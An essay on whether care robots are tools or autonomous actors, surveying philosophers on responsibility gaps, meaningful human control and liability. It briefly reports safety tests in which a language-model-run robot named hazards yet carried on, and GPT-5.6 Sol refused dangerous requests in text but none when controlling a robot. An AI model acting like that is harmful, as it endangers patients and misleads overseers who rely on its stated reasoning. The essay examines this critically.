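Mr Lewis can receive compensation even if everyone was careful, but there may still be nobody he can fairly blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. In 2017, the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons" that could be liable for damage. Supporters pointed out that companies are legal persons though they have no feelings, and that a robot with its own insurance fund would give victims one place to claim when several firms had shaped its behaviour. Opponents, including more than 150 experts who signed an open letter in 2018, objected that the idea overestimated what robots could do, and that legal status might bring rights as well as duties. A manufacturer could also put only a little money into the robot's fund and leave victims to claim from that. A compulsory insurance scheme can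 guarantee payment without making the robot a person. Parliament dropped the idea in 2020, and under the new Directive only people and organisations can be liable.

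## Which decisions make a robot more than a tool

The law treats a care humanoid as a product however many decisions it makes, so the rules on compensation can't show where a tool becomes an autonomous actor. The working definition of an autonomous actor is a machine that makes at least some consequential decisions itself during use. This definition doesn't specify which decisions are consequential, or whether a robot is deciding anything when it follows a rule its owner wrote beforehand.

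Five criteria might make the definition more precise. A machine could be more than a tool if it chooses how to do a task, its makers cannot foresee its behaviour, it decides whether to start, it can refuse an order, or nobody can step in before it does harm.

### Five criteria applied to five machines

| | Hoist | AIREC | Alerting companion robot | The Andersons' robot | Robot run by a language model |
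|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chooses its own means** | No | Yes in simulation, no when replaying a recording | Hardly, because people chose the contact beforehand | Only from six actions | Yes, it selects the skills and their order |
| **Makers cannot foresee its behaviour** | No, apart from faults | Yes in training, no in the replay | No for a timer, partly for changes in mood or routine | No, someone could list every choice | Yes |
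| **Decides whether to start** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Usually not, because it waits for an order |
| **Can refuse an order** | No | No, it only halts at fixed limits | No | It can turn down a resident's request for more delay | Yes |
| **No person can step in before harm** | True if the user is alone | Often true with an adult in its arms | True of a missed fall, not of a false alarm | Seldom true | Depends on the task |

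Each criterion, used alone, gives at least one strange result. When Shirley Ashelford's hoist failed to lower her, she was alone and nobody could step in. If that were enough to make a machine an actor, her hoist would have been one, although it decided nothing. The time available for a rescue shows how dangerous a fault or a bad decision is, whatever caused it.

Unpredictability isn't a reliable sign that a robot is more than a tool either, since dice are also unpredictable. In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, the philosopher Sven Nyholm (2017) points out that someone who knowingly uses dangerous equipment controlled by a randomising algorithm can still be responsible for the harm it causes.

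Even simple devices can start an action unprompted or refuse a request, though both look like decisions. A smoke alarm goes off without an order, and a cash machine refuses to pay out more than the daily limit. Plenty of ordinary equipment also chooses how to do its job, as a ventilator does when it adjusts to a patient's breathing.

The criteria also give conflicting results for the more advanced machines. Under closed-loop control, AIREC would choose every movement of its arms but never whether to lift. The Hyodol doll's inactivity alert goes off unprompted, but the doll does not choose whom to contact. A robot run by a language model can choose how to carry out an order, or refuse it, but in the safety tests it did nothing until someone gave it an order. Ranking the machines by how many criteria they meet would put the language-model robot above the Andersons' robot, the only one of the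 five designed to weigh a patient's wishes against the risk of harm.

Foreseeability is a more useful test when applied to actions the robot starts or refuses. If somebody could have listed beforehand what the robot would do in each situation, and approved the list, that person made most of the choice. The robot made the choice during use if nobody could have predicted what it would do with a particular patient on a particular morning.

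By this test, when a family tells a robot to ring them after three unanswered reminders, the family has made the decision and the robot is a tool. The Andersons' robot is close to the border between tool and autonomous actor. A nurse could review all 1,024 of its possible choices, but until someone does, the software is applying a principle to cases that no ethicist has judged. ElliQ is slightly over the border when it selects which changes in a user's routine to report, and a robot whose language model can refuse an order is well over it.

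The same test applies to how a robot carries out a task when that choice can hurt someone. A linen robot's route around a trolley hardly matters, but a care humanoid that tightens its arms around a struggling patient could injure them, and it has also decided not to stop.

### The case for calling every robot a tool

Bryson (2010), in *Robots Should Be Slaves*, argues that people should build, sell and legally treat robots as property. She uses "slaves" to mean "servants you own", and says that nobody should own a person. She calls a robot an actor that changes the world, and accepts that an autonomous one has its own mechanisms for making decisions. But she argues that people choose its goals, design those mechanisms or determine how it learns, so every robot results from deliberate human decisions.

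Responsibility should therefore work as it does for other tools. If a robot does damage, the fault usually lies with the operator, or with the manufacturer if the robot was badly made. Bryson argues that calling a robot a moral agent is false and lets people escape their own duties. Her example is an unstaffed railway station early on a Sunday, where the train fails to stop and nobody is there to apologise or find a taxi to the airport. Similarly, a daughter might ask a care home why nobody came to her father in the night, and be told only that the robot classed his shouting as a dream.

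Bryson would also avoid giving robots a human shape where possible, and would let owners see the program as well as the friendly interface. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, explains that developers of care humanoids instead use human features to win patients' trust and cooperation, and that these features may lead people with cognitive impairments to mistake a robot for a person. A resident with dementia will judge the robot by its face, even if the manager's policy calls it a tool.

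Other writers defend the word "tool" to protect the meaning of care. Caroline Emmer De Albuquerque Green (2026), in *Who gets to define care in the age of AI?*, argues that technology "must remain a tool, not the definition". She warns that once people accept that a machine can care, they come to treat human company as optional and a simulation of it as good enough. She also distrusts technology companies' use of words such as "dignity" and "wellbeing", which can make a product seem ethical without changing what it does.

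Andtfolk and Estman (2026), in *Social Assistive Robots in Healthcare*, reach a similar position through the nursing theorist Katie Eriksson's idea of caritative caring, which defines caring as a compassionate response to another person's suffering. The carer must be able to answer for the care given. A robot can follow rules that protect a patient's privacy, but it cannot recognise her as a person with dignity or take responsibility for how it treats her. Responsibility stays with carers, designers and institutions. Andtfolk and Estman would still use robots for routine tasks, partly to give carers more time with patients. The evidence for this is mixed. Tamir cites Wright's study of a Japanese nursing home, where robots saved no labour and took up some of the time staff had spent with residents.

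These are good arguments that a robot is not a carer and should not take the blame, but they don't show that its software never chooses between courses of action. Bryson objects to saying that an AI itself makes a decision, because she thinks responsibility should stay with people, but she accepts that an autonomous robot contains decision mechanisms. A robot can therefore be a tool in her sense and also an autonomous actor in the sense used for care humanoids, which doesn't imply moral responsibility. Andtfolk and Estman hold that only humans have the freedom to judge what is good for a patient in a particular situation, and that nobody can delegate it to a machine. Withholding Mrs Hall's tablet because she is dizzy calls for that kind of judgement, so on their view a home should presumably not leave it to a robot, even one that nearly always gets it right.

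### Agency without responsibility

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, separate the question of whether something acts from the question of whether it is responsible. Their guidelines for an agent have three parts:

- **Interactivity:** it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- **Autonomy:** it can change its state without a stimulus.
- **Adaptability:** it can change the rules by which its state changes.

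Floridi and Sanders argue that an agent is a moral agent if it can do good or evil, even without feelings, free will or responsibility. They apply the same reasoning to animals and organisations.

For Floridi and Sanders, whether something meets the guidelines depends on the level of abstraction, meaning the features an observer chooses to consider. A resident may find that her companion robot answers her, speaks up unprompted and seems to get to know her, while an engineer reading the code may find that its rules never change. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* uses this difference to reply that if the table of rules controlling a machine can't change, then from the designer's viewpoint the machine is not a moral agent, and the designer is fully responsible for its behaviour. The Andersons' robot comes close to this case, because all its choices would fit in one table.

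Floridi and Sanders define an agent as good if all its actions respect a threshold on something observable, and evil if any action violates it. For a lifting robot, the threshold might be the greatest pressure its arms may put on a patient's skin. "Evil" is an odd word for a fault that a technician could quickly correct, but the approach would let a hospital establish that a robot had done wrong, and withdraw it, before anyone had settled who was to blame.

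In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, James Moor proposes a scale instead of a single boundary. An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects, and even a digital watch is one if it gets its owner to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has safety built into its design, like a warning system in an aircraft. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many situations and resolve conflicts between principles. A full ethical agent also has features such as consciousness and free will, and the prime example is an ordinary adult.

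A hoist is an ethical impact agent on this scale. AIREC's limits on balance and motor force make it an implicit ethical agent. The Andersons' robot is the best candidate for an explicit ethical agent, though it covers only a narrow set of situations. A robot run by a language model is harder to classify because it can discuss almost any ethical problem but may not act on what it says.

Moor would judge a robot mainly by the reasons it gives for its decisions, because people often disagree about the right answer. This method is harder to rely on now that language models can produce fluent reasons for almost anything, which they could not do when he wrote in 2009. In most of the unsafe trials in Alt's test, the model pointed out the hazard and then went ahead, so a hospital needs to test a robot's actions as well as its explanations.

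Moor also distinguishes between whether a robot can make a decision well and whether it should be allowed to make it. A robot might be able to choose a good meal for someone who would still rather choose for herself. Good test results can't settle whether a care home should let a robot make a decision that belongs to the resident.

Brey (2014) calls machines "moral factors" rather than moral agents, meaning that they are parts of a wider arrangement and have moral implications. The term suits the hoist, whose safety depends on the sling, the carers and the maintenance contract. Brey accepts that future robots may be able to deliberate morally, but expects them to lack other important features of human agents.

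### A nurse and a robot acting together

Nyholm accepts that machines such as automated cars are agents, but denies that they act on their own. He distinguishes several grades of agency. The simplest agent pursues a goal while responding to its surroundings. A more advanced agent also follows rules, sometimes under the supervision of an authority that can stop it or take over. A responsible agent can understand criticism and defend or change its conduct. Nyholm places automated cars in the supervised grade, and most care robots would belong there too.

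He compares this kind of agency to a small child's. A child who plays with her toys while a parent watches is acting on her own initiative. If the parent asks her to rake the leaves and watches how she does it, they are acting together, even if the child does most of the work. Responsibility doesn't depend on who does more of the work. An adult who takes a child along to rob a bank is responsible even if the child holds the gun.

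A nurse who tells a humanoid to get Mr Lewis out of bed is in the parent's position, but so are other people. Nyholm suggests questions for working out which of the humans is most responsible. Applied to the lift, they give divided answers:

| Question | Mr Lewis's transfer |
|---|---|
| **Who is supervising the robot?** | The nurse |
| **Who can start it, take over or stop it?** | The nurse, though stopping may leave him in the air |
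| **Whose preferences does it follow in how it works?** | Mostly the manufacturer's |
| **Who is best placed to observe it?** | The nurse at the bedside |
| **Who understands how it works, at least in outline?** | The manufacturer, especially after an update overnight |

The nurse can see what is happening, and the manufacturer understands why. Nyholm doesn't claim to settle such cases, but says that ownership and people's roles also matter. On that view, the care home would share responsibility because it bought the robot and wrote the rules for using it.

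Nyholm's account is more convincing than the idea of a robot acting alone, because people set the goal of almost every care task. But it depends on effective supervision. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* describes how people who oversee automated systems often have too little time and information, and tend to accept what the system does. A nurse who has eight seconds to catch Mr Lewis from the far end of a corridor cannot supervise the robot in practice. Nyholm also counts the engineers who monitor and update a machine as supervisors. Their updates may protect the next patient, but they come too late to prevent Mr Lewis's fall.

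Nyholm limits his argument to machines that people can control, update or at least stop. If people lose control completely, he accepts that there may be harm for which nobody is responsible.

### The responsibility gap as an argument

Andreas Matthias described this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He observed that a manufacturer transfers control of a machine to its operator by setting out in the manual how the machine will behave. If it behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the result, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. This arrangement no longer works when a machine rewrites its own rules during use. Matthias imagined an advanced version of Sony's robot dog AIBO that learned to gallop to save its battery, then ran into a small child. The parents had only switched it on, and the manufacturer had never programmed it to gallop.

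The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a related argument about autonomous weapons. As Nyholm summarises it, the programmers can't fully predict or control the weapon, the commander's orders don't fully determine what it does, and the weapon can't suffer punishment. Adapted to a care humanoid, the two arguments combine as follows:

1. A person is fairly responsible for a harm only if they knew the relevant facts and had control over what happened.
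2. The makers of a learning robot cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
3. The nurse who starts the robot can't do so either, because her order doesn't determine how it acts.
4. Blaming or punishing the robot makes no sense.
5. So nobody is fairly responsible for some of the harm it does.

Matthias's claim about learning robots concerns machines that change their own rules while in use, so it fits today's care robots less well than it seems to. AIREC's policy had stopped changing before the team recorded its movements, and the Andersons' principle is fixed unless someone retrains it.

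However, a robot can be unpredictable even if it doesn't learn on the ward. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every dangerous request in text but none when it controlled a robot. Nobody could have predicted this from its text answers. Still, makers can often estimate how frequently a robot will go wrong. They may know roughly how many wrong doses a medicine robot will give in a year, though not which residents will get them. A care home that buys the robot knowing this figure is responsible for accepting the risk, even though it can't control each mistake.

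Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning machine without proper warnings, but adds that there may be no safer alternative and that it is unrealistic to expect society to give up such machines. Neither point is convincing for patient lifts, because a hospital can buy a hoist. If it chooses a less predictable machine, it should be able to explain why. Matthias has since put more weight on power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

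Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that someone can be responsible for a harm they could not control. His example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. The driver is not to blame, but it would be callous to drive off and say the death had nothing to do with him. He caused a harm that every driver has a duty to guard against, so he owes the parents an explanation and an acknowledgement of his part. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability.

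By this standard, many people are answerable for harm done by a robot. After Mr Lewis's fall, they might include the engineers who wrote the arm software, the testers, the designers of the nurse's alerts and the hospital that installed the update. Kiener thinks the real difficulty is dealing with so many responsible people.

This improves on telling Mr Lewis that nobody is responsible, but it changes what "responsible" means. He might receive five sincere explanations and still have nobody to blame. John Danaher describes a related problem, the retribution gap, in which people want to punish someone for a serious injury but no human deserves it. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots and Automated Technologies* reports that a robot is not a fit target for blame either, because it lacks the necessary mental capacities. Some accidents with ordinary machines, even the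 one with Kiener's lorry, also leave nobody who deserves punishment. The special danger with robots is that a company could describe a foreseeable fault as one of these unlucky accidents.

### Assigning responsibility in advance

People can also take on responsibility before anything goes wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, begin with the example of a drunk driver. He may be too drunk to control the car when he crashes, but he is responsible because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. They extend this idea, called tracing, to groups of people who design and use a machine.

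A system meets their tracing condition if at least one person involved in designing or using it understands, or is in a position to understand, what the machine can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for the machine.

At least one person must both understand the machine and accept responsibility for what it does. Suppose an engineer knows that a lifting robot can't detect a trapped catheter, but assumes the nurse will be watching for one. The nurse knows she is responsible for the patient, but believes the robot will stop if a tube pulls tight. Both are conscientious, but neither meets this condition, and the patient is in danger as a result.

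The remedy is to make sure one of them has both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that users have a duty to check beforehand whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers must make this check possible. A nurse should be able to find out before her shift how to lower a patient if the robot halts. If a manufacturer changes the procedure overnight without telling her, the manufacturer may be responsible for the resulting harm.

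This reply considerably weakens the argument for a responsibility gap, because lack of control at the bedside no longer shows that nobody is responsible. But the arrangement has to exist before the accident, and a care home can't create it afterwards by pointing to a form the nurse signed without time to understand it.

### Control that follows human reasons

Tracing establishes who answers for a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add a condition called tracking, which concerns how the machine behaves. Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and to the facts those reasons depend on. If those facts changed in a morally relevant way, the system's behaviour should change too.

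A program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs illustrates a failure of tracking. It did well, but researchers discovered that it was relying on snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. A care robot can also give good results for the wrong reason, so it helps to take two situations that look alike and ask whether the robot would treat them differently.

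| System | Two situations that call for different responses | Likely behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| **Hoist with two carers** | The patient stiffens from a spasm or from fear | The carers ask, and lower the patient if necessary |
| **AIREC's learned policy** | The patient pushes because of a spasm or to get free | The same tight hold in both cases |
| **Hyodol's inactivity alert** | A woman is unconscious or staying with her sister | The same alert in both cases |
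| **The Andersons' robot** | A refusal comes from lifelong belief or from delirium | The same choice, if the likely harm is the same |
| **Robot run by a language model** | Someone wants a walking frame out of the way or out of the patient's reach | It may treat both as tidying up |

The hoist does best here because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the human operators as part of the system. The hoist itself responds only to its buttons, but the system formed by the hoist and two attentive carers responds to nearly everything that matters. Replacing one of those carers with a humanoid may leave the patient less protected, even if the humanoid is far more sophisticated than the hoist.

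People can keep meaningful control over a machine through good design and rules about where it is used, without approving each action or standing beside it. They can also change the surroundings to prevent difficult cases, as separate lanes would keep automated cars away from cyclists. In a bedroom, staff could put the wheelchair against the bed so that the robot carries the patient over bare floor only briefly.

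Putting a person in charge doesn't guarantee control. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that a person can't supervise a system effectively if it works too fast or on too large a scale. Care robots are slower than the weapons that prompted this debate, but a nurse supervising eight of them on a medicine round would have a similar problem with scale.

The tracking condition also does not specify whose reasons should count. Mrs Hall wants to skip her tablet, her prescriber wants her to take it, and her daughter wants a phone call. A robot can also be under control and still act wrongly. If a manager set robots to keep residents in their chairs to save on night staff, the robots might follow the manager's reasons perfectly. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, because they regard meaningful control as necessary but not sufficient for good conduct.

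### What depends on the label

In *Patiency Is Not a Virtue*, Bryson leaves it to societies to decide whether AI should count as a moral agent, because they construct both their machines and their ethics. Who made a particular choice is more a matter of fact, and investigators can often tell from the robot's software, its logs and the home's instructions whether a person had decided in advance what the robot would do.

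Describing a robot as autonomous can still affect whom people blame. *Who Is to Blame?* cites research by Serenko, which found that users tend to hold a virtual agent more responsible when it looks more autonomous. This tendency isn't universal, since the Finnish care-home residents firmly refused to blame the robot in their story. But a company that calls its humanoid an autonomous colleague may benefit if people blame the robot instead of the company, which is a good reason not to treat "actor" as meaning "responsible".

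A nurse's checks before the robot gives Mrs Hall her tablet depend on who decides whether she should have it. If the robot is a tool for that decision, it will offer the tablet at eight even if she is dizzy, so a nurse has to see her first. If the robot decides whether to withhold the tablet, the nurse may not need to see every resident, but the home needs evidence of how often the robot wrongly gives a dose and how often it wrongly withholds one. Someone who understands those error rates must also have agreed to take responsibility for them.

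Treating a robot that makes decisions as a tool is dangerous because a care home may test the robot's battery and grip but never its judgement. It is also dangerous to assume that a timed dispenser has judgement, since the home may then leave Mrs Hall alone with a tablet she shouldn't take.

Mr Lewis's claim against the manufacturer for his broken hip depends on whether a defect in the robot injured him. The defect might be a cracked bolt, a badly recorded movement or a learned policy that selected the wrong grip. He doesn't have to prove whether the robot was a tool or an actor, because his right to compensation is the same either way.
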